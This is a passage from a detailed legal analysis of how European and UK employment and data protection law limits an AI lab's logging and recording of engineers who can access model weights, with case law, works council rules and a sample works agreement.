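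Two years later, in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the court considered a supermarket's use of hidden cameras. The store had lost growing sums over several months, up to about €25,000 in one month. The manager told staff about the visible cameras he installed, but not about the hidden ones aimed at the checkout counters. After ten days of footage, the company dismissed 14 people. The judges found no violation. Prior notice remains the general rule but not an absolute one, as the law firm Garrigues explained in *Recording workers with hidden cameras*.

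According to CGLJ's *European Court Holds Secret Surveillance Did Not Violate Employees’ Privacy* (2019), the employer needed a "weighty justification" for monitoring its cashiers without notice, and it had one because it reasonably suspected serious misconduct and its losses were large. The judges added that the slightest suspicion of theft would not be enough. They also held it against the cashiers that they had not used the remedies available to them under Spanish data protection law.

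The supermarket did not know who was stealing and suspected that several employees were acting together. The judgment therefore helps a lab that finds an unexplained copy of its weights and cannot tell whose account the thief used. But the hidden cameras filmed checkout counters used by customers, where a cashier expects little privacy. An engineer's screen is more private, so a lab would need at least as strong a reason to record it secretly.

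### Continuous monitoring, even in the open

Telling staff about monitoring does not always make it lawful. On April 25, 2017, Germany's Federal Labor Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) ruled on a works agreement that allowed software to measure workloads (case 1 ABR 46/15). The software could permanently record, store and evaluate employees' individual work steps by quantitative criteria throughout their working time. According to the court's annual report, the judges accepted the employer's aim of assessing the workload and reorganizing the work as legitimate, but ruled that recording individual steps almost continuously all day went too far.

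This software was used openly, but it recorded too much. That is awkward for a lab because command logs and session recordings also capture individual work steps. An engineer who spends most of the day connected to the weight servers would leave a nearly complete record of her work.

Article 26 of Ordinance 3 to the Swiss Labor Act bans systems intended to monitor employees' behavior at work. Employers may use monitoring systems they need for other reasons, such as security, but must design and arrange them so that they do not impair employees' health or freedom of movement. A lab with an office in Zurich would rely on this exception, but a recording made to protect weights also shows how the engineer behaves.

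In a 2009 case about a jewelry shop (6B_536/2009), Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court did not apply the ban to a hidden camera in the room with the cash register, where staff spent only short periods. The court was much stricter about monitoring software in 2013 (BGE 139 II 7). A civil protection organization in the canton of Ticino suspected an employee of misusing his computer and secretly installed a program that recorded his activity and took screenshots for about three months. The court found this unlawful and disproportionate, since the employer could have blocked websites or analyzed its ordinary logs, and did not allow the employer to use the results.

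The outcome suggests that in Switzerland, even a genuine suspicion may not justify screen capture if the employer could settle the matter by checking ordinary logs. A lab could often do this with its command log.

### Whether recording only weight sessions is different

Apart from the supermarket and the jeweler, these employers mostly wanted to check how staff behaved or how much they worked. The keylogger cases concerned computers that people use for everything. The example lab would tell its 24 people exactly what it records, and would record only while someone is connected to the weights. It is debatable whether this takes the lab outside the rulings.

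The lab's best support comes from the keylogger ruling itself. The court said that measures less intrusive than a keylogger can be lawful without any initial suspicion. According to the Bundesarbeitsgericht's annual report, this applies above all to open monitoring that is meant to prevent breaches of duty and follows abstract criteria, without singling out anyone as a suspect. Recording every session that connects to the model weights fits most of that description, because staff know about it and the same criterion applies to everyone, from the head of research to a new hire.

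The lab can also say that its recording is less intrusive than the keylogger because its engineers have protections the web developer lacked. An engineer can write to her doctor or do her banking outside the session, and she decides when the recording starts because she decides when to connect. If the lab records at the gateway and captures only what the server displays, it will not normally capture passwords, since a command line usually does not show them as the user types.

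But the court allowed open monitoring only if it was less intrusive than a keylogger. A recording of everything a person typed and saw is the same kind of record as a keylogger's, only shorter. Schreiner concluded from the keylogger ruling and *Bărbulescu* that an employer without a suspicion should monitor only the flow of communication or the browser history. He also advised employers to use random checks instead of constant surveillance. On that advice, a lab could keep an access log and inspect a sample of sessions, but it could not record all of them.

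Others have applied the keylogger ruling well beyond secret monitoring. In a 2022 article on regulators' cases, the German legal publisher IWW discussed software for recording working hours at home, some of which counts keystrokes or takes regular screenshots. It cited the ruling and called these functions generally unlawful, although employees who log their hours with such software presumably know it is there.

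Schreiner's distinction between flow and content seems too strict for a weight server. It protects private messages and browsing, and commands to a server that holds only models are neither. IWW's position is also easier to defend for time-tracking software, which can work without screenshots, than for security recordings. Gateway recording therefore probably falls outside the keylogger ruling. Recording the whole desktop during a session probably falls under it, even with a notice, because the recording would capture mail and chat, the kind of private content that concerned the judges. A lab that wanted to record the whole desktop would need the concrete suspicion that the court required.

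The workload ruling is a bigger obstacle, and how big depends on how much time staff spend connected to the weights. Suppose a lab records only those sessions. If an engineer connects twice a week for 40 minutes, the lab records about 3 percent of her 40-hour week, which is far from continuous monitoring. But if her colleague debugs training runs on the same servers for seven hours of an eight-hour day, the lab records almost 90 percent of his day, so the restriction hardly limits how much it monitors him.

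The lab could argue that it never computes productivity figures from the recordings, which is a real difference from the workload case, where evaluation was the purpose. But the judges objected to what the system made possible, so a policy against computing those figures may not persuade them. It would be safer to keep only a command log for routine work and start recording when someone copies, moves or exports weights, or changes who has permission to. The colleague's recorded time would then fall from hours a day to minutes.

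### What a lab can do once it has a concrete suspicion

An employer with a concrete suspicion may do much more, including monitor staff in secret. In slides titled *Täterschutz durch Datenschutz?* ("Protecting offenders through data protection?"), Koch, a presiding judge at the Federal Labor Court, traced the German rules to a 2003 case about a beverage store. Stock was disappearing, so the employer installed a camera above the cash register. It recorded an employee scanning fictitious receipts for returned bottles and pocketing the money. The court admitted the footage because the employer had a concrete suspicion, had exhausted milder means and had practically no other way to find out what was happening. The surveillance also had to be proportionate overall.

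In *2 AZR 395/15* (2016), the Bundesarbeitsgericht considered a simple initial suspicion sufficient if it went beyond vague signs and conjecture. The court held in *Außerordentliche Kündigung* (2017), a case about surveillance by a private detective, that suspicion of a serious breach of duty can be enough, even if no crime is suspected. Earlier rulings also accepted a suspicion against a group if the employer could define the group by place and function.

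The engineer's late-night copying in the example lab probably meets the threshold. The logs tie a specific act to her account, and taking trade secrets for a competitor is a crime in Germany. If someone else may have used her password, the suspicion could extend to the few colleagues who could have done so, but hardly to all 60 people in the office.

A high behavior score alone should not be enough to justify secret recording. With 60 false alerts a year among 24 people, recording after every alert would put the average innocent employee under surveillance two or three times a year. The analyst has to review the entries behind the score and write down what they find. German law requires an employer investigating a crime to document the facts behind its suspicion, and a note written before the monitoring starts is much more convincing than one written for the trial.

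The lab may then record the suspect's whole desktop or, in an extreme case, install a keylogger on her work computer, for a short period and with very few people viewing the results. It should first check whether it can answer the question from the existing logs. It also has to decide whether to let her keep her access. Cutting off her access protects the weights, but a recording on the weight servers would then capture little, and leaving it in place to gather evidence risks a loss the lab can never reverse. In most cases it is better to cut off access at once, preserve the logs that would otherwise expire, and leave the search for a buyer to the police.

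Private correspondence may remain off limits even then. The law firm Meyer-Köring (2025) described a case in which an employer had read an employee's WhatsApp messages. The regional labor court did not have to decide whether a concrete suspicion could justify this, but indicated that it probably could not. A lab that suspects an employee of selling weights should therefore not assume that it may open her private chats just because she used them on a company laptop.

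### Unlawful logs in a dismissal case

If the lab dismisses the engineer and she sues, she does not automatically win even if its logs turn out to be unlawful. German civil law has no categorical ban on illegally obtained evidence, as the law firm GÖRG pointed out in *Federal Labour Court* (2017), so judges weigh case by case whether to admit it. Since 2023 they have ruled more in favor of employers, at least if the monitoring was open.

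In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Offene Videoüberwachung* (2 AZR 296/22, 2023), a foundry accused a team spokesman of collecting pay for an extra shift he had not worked. He had entered the grounds on June 2, 2018, through a turnstile that registered his pass. After an anonymous tip, the company checked footage from a clearly visible camera with a warning sign at the same gate. The company said the footage showed him leaving before the shift began, and it dismissed him in October 2019. The lower court considered the recording unlawful and refused to use it.

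The Federal Labor Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) disagreed and sent the case back, as it did the same day in a parallel case, *2 AZR 297/22* (2023). It began with the GDPR, which gives courts their own legal basis for using personal data. Article 17 normally requires the deletion of unlawfully collected data, but makes an exception for data needed to pursue or defend legal claims. Judges can therefore consider a recording that the employer made unlawfully.

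Courts must exclude the footage only if the employee's fundamental rights make that imperative. They generally do not when the monitoring was open and the breach of duty was deliberate, because the employee knew about the camera and acted anyway. How long the employer kept the footage before viewing it normally does not matter either. The court left open whether it would exclude evidence from open monitoring that seriously violated fundamental rights. On one view it considered, exclusion would also require damages and fines to be wholly inadequate as sanctions. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint about the ruling in February 2024.

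Giving notice therefore matters a great deal for a lab in a later trial. A lab that announced its gateway recordings but kept them for a year instead of deleting them after a few weeks, as required, could probably still use one to prove that an engineer had deliberately copied a model. If it had used a secret keylogger without prior suspicion, it would be in the same position as the IT company. An announced keylogger falls between these two cases and might well be the kind of serious violation on which the court left the question open. The court also held that a works agreement cannot bar evidence that procedural law allows, so the works council cannot settle the matter in advance.

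When the court in the WhatsApp case excluded the messages as evidence, it ignored even the parts that the employee did not dispute, as Meyer-Köring reported. It still upheld his dismissal without notice because the other evidence was sufficient. A lab should therefore keep its access log and command log separate from any more intrusive recording, and investigate from the lawful logs first. If those logs alone show the copying, the loss of a screen recording will not decide the case. Theft of a model, unlike the web developer's game, is also so serious that it would hardly require a warning before dismissal.

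Other countries treat unlawful evidence differently. In comments published with Schreiner's article, an Austrian lawyer expected Austria's Supreme Court to find the keylogger unlawful but still let the employer use the data it had recorded. An Italian lawyer described a 2005 Milan case about a similar program, Super Scout, in which the judges did not let the employer use the data to justify a dismissal. The European Court of Human Rights allows both approaches. In *López Ribalda*, it also held that using the hidden footage had not made the trial unfair.

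An employer that wins the dismissal case may still owe damages for the monitoring. In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *8 AZR 225/23* (2024), an employer had a detective watch an employee it suspected of faking an illness. The detective noted how the man moved, and so recorded information about his health without sufficient grounds. The court upheld an award of €1,500 in damages. This sum is small for an AI company, but 24 people could each claim it, and the data protection authority could also impose a fine.

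## When staff representatives must agree to logging first

In Germany, a log that complies with the GDPR can still be unlawful if the employer started it without the works council's agreement. The example lab needs that agreement before it logs its four engineers in Munich. An office of 60 people has a council of five members. Almost everyone in the office can vote for them, so most of the council may never work with the weights.

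The right comes from section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, which governs German works councils. In the English version on the Federal Ministry of Justice's website, the right applies whenever an employer wants to install or operate "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees."

### Which systems count as monitoring

Logs that a lab designed only to protect weights can still require staff representatives' agreement. The Federal Labor Court ruled in 1975 that a device is "designed" for monitoring if it is merely suitable for it, and employers who argue that they have no interest in monitoring anyone have been losing since. The rule applies whatever the employer intends, even if nobody ever evaluates the data. The court reasoned that employees are equally affected whether monitoring is the aim or a side effect, according to the law firm Luther's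 *Perennial issue* (2021).

In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Grundsatzbeschwerde* (2018), an employer switched from keeping attendance records by hand to typing them into a Microsoft Excel spreadsheet. Its works council obtained an order that barred the entries unless the council or a conciliation board approved them. The company sought permission to appeal, arguing that everyday software should need approval only above some threshold of significance. The court refused because it considered it obvious that there is no such threshold. Digital attendance data makes it possible for an employer to monitor staff, whichever program holds it.

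In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2024), a clothing chain with a parent company in Dublin had given staff in its German stores headsets that connected all wearers in one shared conversation. The system could not record speech, but the court still counted it as monitoring because managers in the store could listen at any time and recognize people by their voices. An employee could not avoid this by taking the headset off, since a manager might conclude that she wasn't working. An IT desk in Dublin could also see when each headset connected. The court did not count this as monitoring because staff took any headset from a pool each day and nobody noted who had which, so the data could not be linked to a person.

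All five levels of logging in the example lab meet this test, because even the access log links each act to a named account. The lab would also need the council's agreement to let a security analyst watch sessions live, even if it stored nothing.

The lab might still need the council's agreement if the Munich engineers shared one account, as staff shared the pool of headsets, because collecting data about a group can also require agreement if the pressure on the group reaches its individual members. The court accepted this in an earlier case about six to eight people doing piecework as a team. Four engineers are a smaller group, but their pay does not depend on joint output, so the comparison is uncertain. With a shared account, the lab would also no longer know which of the four had copied a model. Replacing names with codes does not remove the need for agreement either, as long as the lab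 can reverse the codes.

Some checks on staff fall outside the section. In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Mitbestimmung bei automatisiertem Namensabgleich* (2017), an employer had compared employees' names with the EU's anti-terrorism lists. The council had no say under no. 6 because a match shows nothing about how someone behaves or performs at work. A lab could probably check the names of people with weight access against such lists on the same basis.

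The Federal Administrative Court, which decides similar disputes in the public sector, adopted a narrower test in May 2023. Its two cases concerned social media pages run by a pension insurer and a university hospital, where visitors could post comments about individual employees. According to the law firm GÖRG's *IT co-determination updates* (2024), the court asked whether, in the actual circumstances, the stored data were likely to be extensive enough to put staff under monitoring pressure. Lawyers at POELLATH welcomed the ruling because it makes co-determination depend on the individual case. But the Federal Labor Court had found a co-determination right in a comparable case in 2016, and it repeated its own test in the headset decision, more than a year after the administrative court's ruling.

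The choice of test would make little difference to a lab. An engineer who knows that a guarded server stores every command she enters is under monitoring pressure whichever test applies. Only a very sparse log, such as a list of failed logins, might fall outside the narrower test.

### How the lab and the council reach an agreement

The lab must first inform the council. Section 80 requires comprehensive information "in good time," and the council can ask for any documents it needs. For AI systems, the employer must also inform the council at the planning stage, before making its final decisions, according to the law firm Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026). If the lab wants AI-based behavior scoring, the council can also call in an expert at the lab's expense. The council does not have to prove that it needs the expert, because the act presumes the need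 whenever a council has to assess AI.

A security team may be reluctant to explain its alerts to five colleagues, since anyone who knows the rules can try to evade them. The act requires council members and their experts to keep business secrets, but only if the employer has expressly declared the information confidential, so the lab should mark its documents confidential. It can probably describe which data an alert uses without disclosing the exact threshold.

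Negotiations on IT systems typically take months, according to GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025). If negotiations fail, either side can turn to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides choose an independent chair. If they cannot agree on the chair or the number of members, the labor court decides. In a Bavarian dispute about recording working hours, a labor court considered two members per side sufficient, according to the regional labor court (Landesarbeitsgericht) that heard the appeal.

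The chair does not take part in the first vote. If it ends in a tie, the board resumes its discussion and the chair joins the second vote, so the chair often casts the deciding vote. The employer pays for the board. The board's decision replaces the agreement the two sides did not reach, and each side has two weeks to challenge it in court for exceeding the board's powers.

A council can therefore delay and shape a log, but it probably can't block it forever. An independent chair is unlikely to refuse all access logging for a lab's most valuable files. Whole-desktop recording would be much harder to get past the board, and a lab that insists on it could go months without any new logging.

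Either side can normally end the resulting works agreement with three months' notice, but its terms on monitoring stay in force until a new agreement replaces them.

If the lab starts logging without approval, the council can ask a labor court for a preliminary injunction, even against a system that is already running. The court can threaten a fine of up to €10,000 for each breach of its order. Covington adds that a measure may have no legal effect until the council or the board has approved it, so a court might find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on it. A large AI company could easily pay the fine, but the injunction could force it to choose between leaving the Munich engineers' sessions unlogged and cutting off their access to the weights.

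The act makes no exception for urgent cases, and courts have considered one only for extreme emergencies such as fires. A lab that finds an unexplained copy of its weights therefore cannot count on being allowed to install new monitoring immediately. It should agree with the council in advance on what it may do when it has a suspicion. If the lab records something without the council's agreement, that breach alone does not make the recording inadmissible in a dismissal case.

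### Where the right ends

Employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, but they don't have to. Without a council, no one has a say under section 87, and only the GDPR and the rulings on monitoring limit the lab. This can change quickly, because three employees can call the meeting that starts an election. Covington points out that the new council can then claim co-determination over systems already running. A lab without a council should therefore build only logs that it could defend before a conciliation board.

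The council also does not represent executives. The definition is narrow and mainly covers people who can hire and dismiss staff on their own authority, hold a general power of attorney, or make important business decisions largely free of instructions. The head of the Munich office may qualify, but high pay or access to the company's most valuable files does not make an engineer an executive.

The council has no say on matters "prescribed by legislation," the limit of most interest to an AI company. The labor court in the Bavarian case explained that when a statute requires working hours to be recorded, the council has no say in whether to record them but has a right to help decide how.

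The AI Act's general duty of adequate cybersecurity leaves a lab even more to decide than a duty to record hours does, so it is very unlikely to remove the need for the council's agreement. The voluntary code of practice is an even weaker argument for bypassing the council. The council could insist on negotiating which fields to log, how long to keep them and who may search them, because a lab following the code would still have to make those decisions. This would be true even if the lab had little real choice about following the code, as it could argue, because doing so is the easiest way to avoid a dispute with the Commission.

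In cases about security at nuclear facilities, by contrast, the Federal Labor Court accepted that a binding order from an authority can exclude co-determination if it leaves the employer no choice. If the AI Office ordered a lab to record specific fields, the Munich council would probably lose its say over those fields, but not over anything the order left open.

### Systems run from abroad

The lab's security team cannot avoid the works council by running the logs from San Francisco. The headset system's IT desk was in Dublin, and the court still applied German law to the stores. In a 2004 case (1 ABR 7/03), an employer's staff worked at a customer's site and had to pass the customer's fingerprint scanner. The court held that the works council still had a say and that the employer had to secure this in its contract with the customer. The lab's German subsidiary should similarly get a written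 commitment from its parent company that the San Francisco team will follow the Munich agreement.

The parent company's role can affect which works council the lab has to deal with. The council in the headset case lost because the right belonged to the central works council, which represents several workplaces of one company and had already signed an agreement on the headsets. The Bundesarbeitsgericht required a compelling need for a uniform rule and found a technical one, because the whole system was maintained from Dublin and the store had no IT department. An employer's wish for consistency or lower costs would not have been enough. The court reached the same result in *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2022) for a company-wide installation of Microsoft Office 365 that allowed central monitoring.

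An agreement with the wrong council does not satisfy section 87. As long as Munich is the lab's only German office, the right council is the local one. If the lab opened a second office in Berlin and staff there elected a council too, the two councils would form a central council, which would probably be responsible for any logging system run from San Francisco.

### Whether a council can insist on data protection terms

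Councils often use these negotiations to demand rules on data protection in general. On December 5, 2024, the regional labor court of Hesse decided that they cannot force an employer to accept such rules (5 TaBV 4/24). A company was introducing a personnel system called HCM – People Engine, and a conciliation board had settled the works agreement. The agreement described the software's functions and when the employer could use log data to monitor performance and behavior, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* (2025). The council went to court because it thought the agreement didn't cover data protection fully enough, especially processing in the United States. Simmons & Simmons reported that the agreement contained some data protection provisions, while GÖRG reported that it had no specific ones.

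The court upheld the agreement. Section 87 does not apply to matters that legislation already regulates, and the GDPR regulates data protection. The employer and the council may agree on more specific rules, but a conciliation board cannot impose them. The council keeps its right to information and its task of checking that the employer obeys the law.

Nine months after the decision, Simmons & Simmons mentioned no appeal and left open whether other regional courts would follow. *EuGH*, from the law firm CMS, also treats data protection as outside co-determination. Employee-side lawyers disagree. *Rundbrief #64* (2024), a newsletter from Arbeitnehmeranwälte, a network of firms that advise works councils, announced an article on data protection and co-determination in IT systems with the words "Betriebsräte regeln beides" (works councils settle both).

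The two subjects are hard to separate in a dispute about logs. GÖRG, which welcomed the decision, still listed a system's purposes, access rights, links to other systems and possible uses for monitoring as typical contents of a works agreement. The council in Munich can therefore negotiate about who searches the logs and for what purpose. GÖRG's list does not include retention, but the council has a good argument that retention is part of monitoring, because a manager can reconstruct a colleague's habits from a year of entries but not from a week's. The safeguards for sending data to the United States and the wording of the privacy notice are more clearly for the lab alone to decide.

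A lab would gain little from refusing to discuss those matters. It has to comply with the GDPR anyway, and its council can ask for the documents and complain to the data protection authority if something is missing.

### The dispute over broad co-determination

Employers' lawyers have criticized the Federal Labor Court's reading for decades. Luther calls it simply incorrect, because the statute says "designed" and its drafters meant equipment whose purpose was monitoring. Applying the court's reading, a regional court in Nuremberg held in 2017 that even a shared Outlook calendar needs the council's approval. Felix Hörl of the law firm Eversheds Sutherland wrote in an article for the human resources association SHRM that people often call the provision the works council's "Swiss army knife." Luther also complains that some councils obstruct new software just to exercise their rights.

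The criticism has reached the government. According to Covington, the governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI while respecting co-determination. The coalition expects employers' associations and trade unions to develop proposals, which could include changes to the Works Constitution Act.

The Bundesarbeitsgericht bases its reading on the fact that employees often cannot notice technical monitoring and usually cannot avoid it. Unions add that the employer's stated purpose offers little protection. In November 2026, the Austrian trade union federation (ÖGB) published *Künstliche Intelligenz darf unterstützen, aber nicht ausspionieren* in response to Smart Reports, an Anthropic feature that lets companies analyze how their staff use AI and, in some settings, attribute the results to individual employees. Sebastian Klocker, the federation's expert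 on digitalization, argued that people should look especially closely when companies stress that such a system is not meant for monitoring individuals. The federation wants employers to involve works councils before they buy the software.

The critics have a point about calendars and attendance lists, where months of negotiation protect staff from very little. Their case is much weaker for logs of weight access, which exist to record what people do. Delay is the more serious objection, because an insider could steal the weights while the conciliation board is meeting. But an output limit that only stops large transfers needs hardly any data about individuals, so the lab can probably introduce it while the talks continue.

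### A works agreement for the four engineers in Munich

In outline, an agreement could look like this. The periods and numbers are suggestions that no court has tested.

1. Scope: The agreement covers the logging of Munich employees whose accounts can read, copy or change model weights. It also protects colleagues whose data the logs capture by accident. An annex lists the systems.
2. Purpose: The lab uses the logs to detect, investigate and prove unauthorized access to weights, and to show reviewers that its controls work. It does not use them to assess performance, working hours or attendance.
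3. Log fields: The access log contains the account, the file or system, the time, the source address and whether the system granted access. The command log covers only the weight servers and contains the command, the destination and the amount of data. The system masks passwords before storing anything.
4. Recordings: The gateway records a session only from the moment someone copies, moves or exports weights or changes permissions. Outside the procedure in clause 8, the lab does not record keystrokes on laptops, whole desktops, mail, chat or browsers.
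5. Scoring: Software may score only the volume and timing of traffic from the weight servers. A person reviews each alert before anyone acts on it.
6. Retention: The lab deletes access entries after 12 months, commands after 6 months and recordings after 21 days, unless a documented investigation needs them. It keeps a running total of the data each account has moved for as long as the account has weight access.
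7. Searches: Two named analysts may search the logs and see codes in place of names. Someone outside the security team holds the key. Line managers and the personnel department have no access. The lab logs every search, and the same rules apply to searches from San Francisco.
8. Suspicion: If concrete facts point to theft or another serious breach, the head of security writes them down, and may block the account and preserve the entries at once. The lab may then identify the employee. Further recording requires a written explanation of why the existing logs are insufficient, covers only the suspect's work devices and ends after 14 days. The lab informs a designated council member within 24 hours and hears the employee before deciding on any sanction.
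9. Outside recipients: Reviewers receive totals and coded extracts. They see names only if they cannot answer a specific question without them, and the lab tells the council and the engineer beforehand. The lab gives public authorities what the law requires.
10. Oversight: Every three months, the lab shows the council how many alerts and searches there were, who searched and why.
11. Changes: Security updates need no new agreement. New log fields, data sources or scoring methods do.
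12. Term: Either side may give three months' notice. The terms continue to apply until a new agreement replaces them.

The negotiators would probably argue most about clause 8. Luther's sample wording for software agreements lets an employer start monitoring on a "justified, concrete and documented suspicion" and requires it only to inform the council. A council would prefer a right to approve each case. That right would be risky for a lab, because a thief needs only minutes to copy a model, and five people might not keep the investigation secret. Informing one member promptly is a reasonable compromise if the agreement names a deputy in case that member is the suspect. The lab should also declare the matter confidential in writing.

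Clause 7 protects the engineers less than it seems to, because an analyst who knows the team will soon work out which of four codes belongs to the colleague who always works late. The council should therefore focus its bargaining on the restriction on purposes and the log of searches, which matter more than the codes.

The council might ask for permanent read access to the logs so that it can check on the lab directly. Heuking's *Permanent Data Access for Local Works Councils* (2026) describes why this is a bad idea. A company had given its councils permanent access to its time-recording system, and one of them made a spreadsheet of all employees' sick days and stored it unencrypted on an internal drive. The company cut off the access, and the regional labor court in Cologne refused to restore it, finding permanent access unnecessary for the councils' work and incompatible with data protection.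 Clause 10 enables the Munich council to spot misuse without letting it browse the engineers' records.

Clause 11 matters because security software changes constantly. According to Luther, an update requires the council's agreement only if it makes more intensive or new kinds of monitoring possible. A cloud software vendor may add such a function without the lab noticing, so someone on the security team should check the release notes for new or expanded monitoring capabilities. The agreement contains no ban on using logs in court, since such a ban would not bind judges.

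### Austria, the Netherlands, Italy and France

Staff representatives also have a role in other EU countries, but their rights vary greatly in strength. The table lists these countries from the strongest rights to the weakest, with Germany for comparison.

| Country | What the employer needs | If the representatives refuse | If there are no representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | A works agreement, if the monitoring affects human dignity | The employer cannot go ahead | Each employee's consent |
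| Netherlands | The works council's consent | A court can give permission instead | No collective approval |
| Germany | The works council's agreement | A conciliation board decides | No collective approval |
| Italy | An agreement with union representatives | The labor inspectorate can authorize the system | The inspectorate's authorization |
| France | Consultation of the staff committee | The employer may go ahead | No consultation |

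An Austrian works council can veto monitoring that affects human dignity, and no conciliation board can overrule it. The ÖGB lists video surveillance, GPS tracking and the recording of work performance through the tools people use as examples of monitoring that requires a works agreement. Session recording would very probably require one too. An access log alone might not affect human dignity. A weaker rule on systems for staff data could then apply, which lets a conciliation board replace the council's consent. If the lab opened an office in Vienna, it could therefore end up with access logs there but no session recordings.

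Dutch law explicitly covers systems that are "suitable" for observing attendance, behavior or performance, as well as those intended for that purpose. German courts had to decide whether their law did the same. Dutch law also explicitly gives the works council a right of consent over rules on staff data, a power the Hesse court denied to German councils. If an employer goes ahead without consent, the council has a month to declare the decision void. Only companies with at least 50 employees must have a council, so a small research office in Amsterdam might not have one.

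In Italy, an employer may introduce equipment that can monitor workers remotely only for organizational, production or safety reasons or to protect company property. Guarding weights clearly counts as protecting company property. An Italian office without union representatives needs permission from the labor inspectorate before it starts logging, unlike a German office without a works council. The law exempts tools for registering access and attendance. A lab might argue that an access log is one of these tools, but relying on that argument would be unwise because the Garante rejected Lombardy's attempt to treat its logs as exempt.

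French employers must inform and consult the staff committee before deciding to introduce a way to monitor employees, at least in companies with 50 or more staff. The committee cannot veto the plan, but courts can enforce the consultation requirement. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend AI tools that it had begun to introduce before the consultation was over. A lab in Paris could therefore record sessions against the committee's advice if it had waited for that advice and could justify the recordings under the GDPR.

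## United Kingdom rules on monitoring staff

The example lab needs nobody's agreement to record its six engineers in London, because no UK law gives staff representatives a veto like that of German works councils. It still faces much the same proportionality test as in Munich, because the UK GDPR kept the EU's requirements of necessity and fairness, and UK courts must take account of European human rights judgments such as *Bărbulescu*. The maximum fine for a serious breach of the UK GDPR is £17.5 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

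### The Information Commissioner's guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has published guidance on what employers "must," "should" and "could" do when they monitor workers. The ICO's *Employment practices and data protection* uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice. An employer that departs from good practice has to be able to show that it complies with the law in another way. The guidance also covers contractors, so a freelance engineer with access to model weights has the same protection.

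The employer must first decide why it is monitoring. Security can be a purpose, according to the ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers*, but employers should not monitor workers "just in case." "Security" alone is too broad a purpose for a lab to record. "Detecting unauthorized copying of model weights" is better because it helps the lab decide which data it needs. For example, the lab clearly doesn't need to log an engineer's typing speed for that purpose.

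The employer also needs a legal basis. The ICO considers consent unsuitable in most jobs, and it accepts legal obligation only if the employer can point to a specific provision or official guidance that sets out the duty. A UK employer cannot rely on the EU's AI Act for this, since the obligation must come from UK law. That leaves legitimate interests, which the ICO considers less suitable if workers would not reasonably expect the monitoring. The ICO gives the example of a miner, who would expect to wear a tracking device underground, and an office worker, who would not expect to wear one at her desk. An engineer's position is more like the miner's only while she is connected to a server that holds model weights.

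The employer must also choose the least intrusive means. The ICO gives the example of an employer who finds that a few remote workers started later than they had recorded, and then gives senior managers automatic webcam images of staff. This is probably unlawful because the employer could have checked login times instead. In 2024 the ICO enforced this principle by ordering Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees, since ID cards or fobs could have recorded attendance.

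The ICO also suggests blocking unsuitable websites, which reduces the need to monitor for visits to them. A lab can likewise remove mail, chat and the browser from the remote desktop that engineers use to work with weights, so a recording of that desktop would contain hardly any private information.

As in the EU, recordings that are likely to capture sensitive data need an additional justification. In the ICO's example, a bank that monitors all staff email needs one because it may pick up messages to union representatives, while a bank that monitors staff transactions for fraud does not. UK law accepts preventing or detecting unlawful acts as a justification, but the monitoring must serve a substantial public interest. A lab would have to argue that guarding its weights protects the public and not just its profits. That is plausible for a model that could help attackers break into hospitals,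 but much less so for one that transcribes meetings.

The employer must also tell workers about monitoring before it starts. Documenting excessive monitoring in a policy does not make it lawful, and workers may base their expectations on the employer's actual practice. The ICO says an employer that bans personal calls but tolerates a few cannot rely on the ban to justify monitoring. A lab that bans private chats on the remote desktop but tolerates them for a year would have the same problem.

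Keystroke monitoring is one of the ICO's examples of high-risk data use, so an employer must complete an impact assessment before starting it. The ICO recommends an assessment for other monitoring as well. During the assessment, the employer should seek the views of workers or their representatives, or record its reasons for not doing so. This consultation is the closest equivalent to the Munich works council's role, but it is far weaker because the lab can start recording despite the engineers' objections.

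Employers must also take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate. The ICO gives the example of a computer that resets to the wrong time zone and produces misleading data. If a server in California that stores model weights logs local time, a London engineer who connects at 7:40 a.m. will appear to have connected at 11:40 p.m. the night before. Software that checks for unusual hours could flag her every morning. The ICO wants workers to be able to see and challenge such results.

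The UK GDPR sets no retention periods, so the lab must justify its own. Workers can request their data, as in the EU, so the ICO advises employers choosing a monitoring system to consider how easily they could retrieve that data. A recorder that files sessions by server and date, but not by user, would make every request hard to answer.

Under the regulator's guidance, covert monitoring is acceptable only in exceptional circumstances. The employer should have grounds to suspect a crime or gross misconduct, and telling workers about the monitoring should be likely to make that harder to prevent or detect. Senior management should authorize the monitoring, and the employer must do an impact assessment. The monitoring should target specific evidence, be as short as possible, involve few people and stop when the investigation ends. It should not usually capture personal emails or other communications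 that workers would reasonably expect to be private. This is close to the German standard, which comes from a court.

### What the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK GDPR, and its data protection provisions are all in force. The act names the security of network and information systems as an example of a legitimate interest. Its definition of security comes from the UK's cybersecurity regulations and covers stored data of any kind, so it fits model weights better than Recital 49 of the EU's GDPR, which defines security in terms of personal data. The lab still has to show that each log is necessary and weigh its interest against the engineers' interests.

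The act also created a short list of "recognised legitimate interests," which includes detecting, investigating and preventing crime. An employer that needs data for one of these purposes does not have to do the balancing test, but it must still show that using the data is necessary, and workers can still object.

Copying weights is not automatically a crime in the UK. Under English law, confidential information is not property that someone can steal, as a court held in *Oxford v Moss*, a case about a student who obtained an exam paper in advance. But an insider who copies weights to sell them would probably commit fraud by abuse of position. The official notes to the Fraud Act 2006 give the example of an employee who clones his company's software to sell it. Accessing a computer without authorization is also a crime, and so is obtaining trade secrets for a foreign power.

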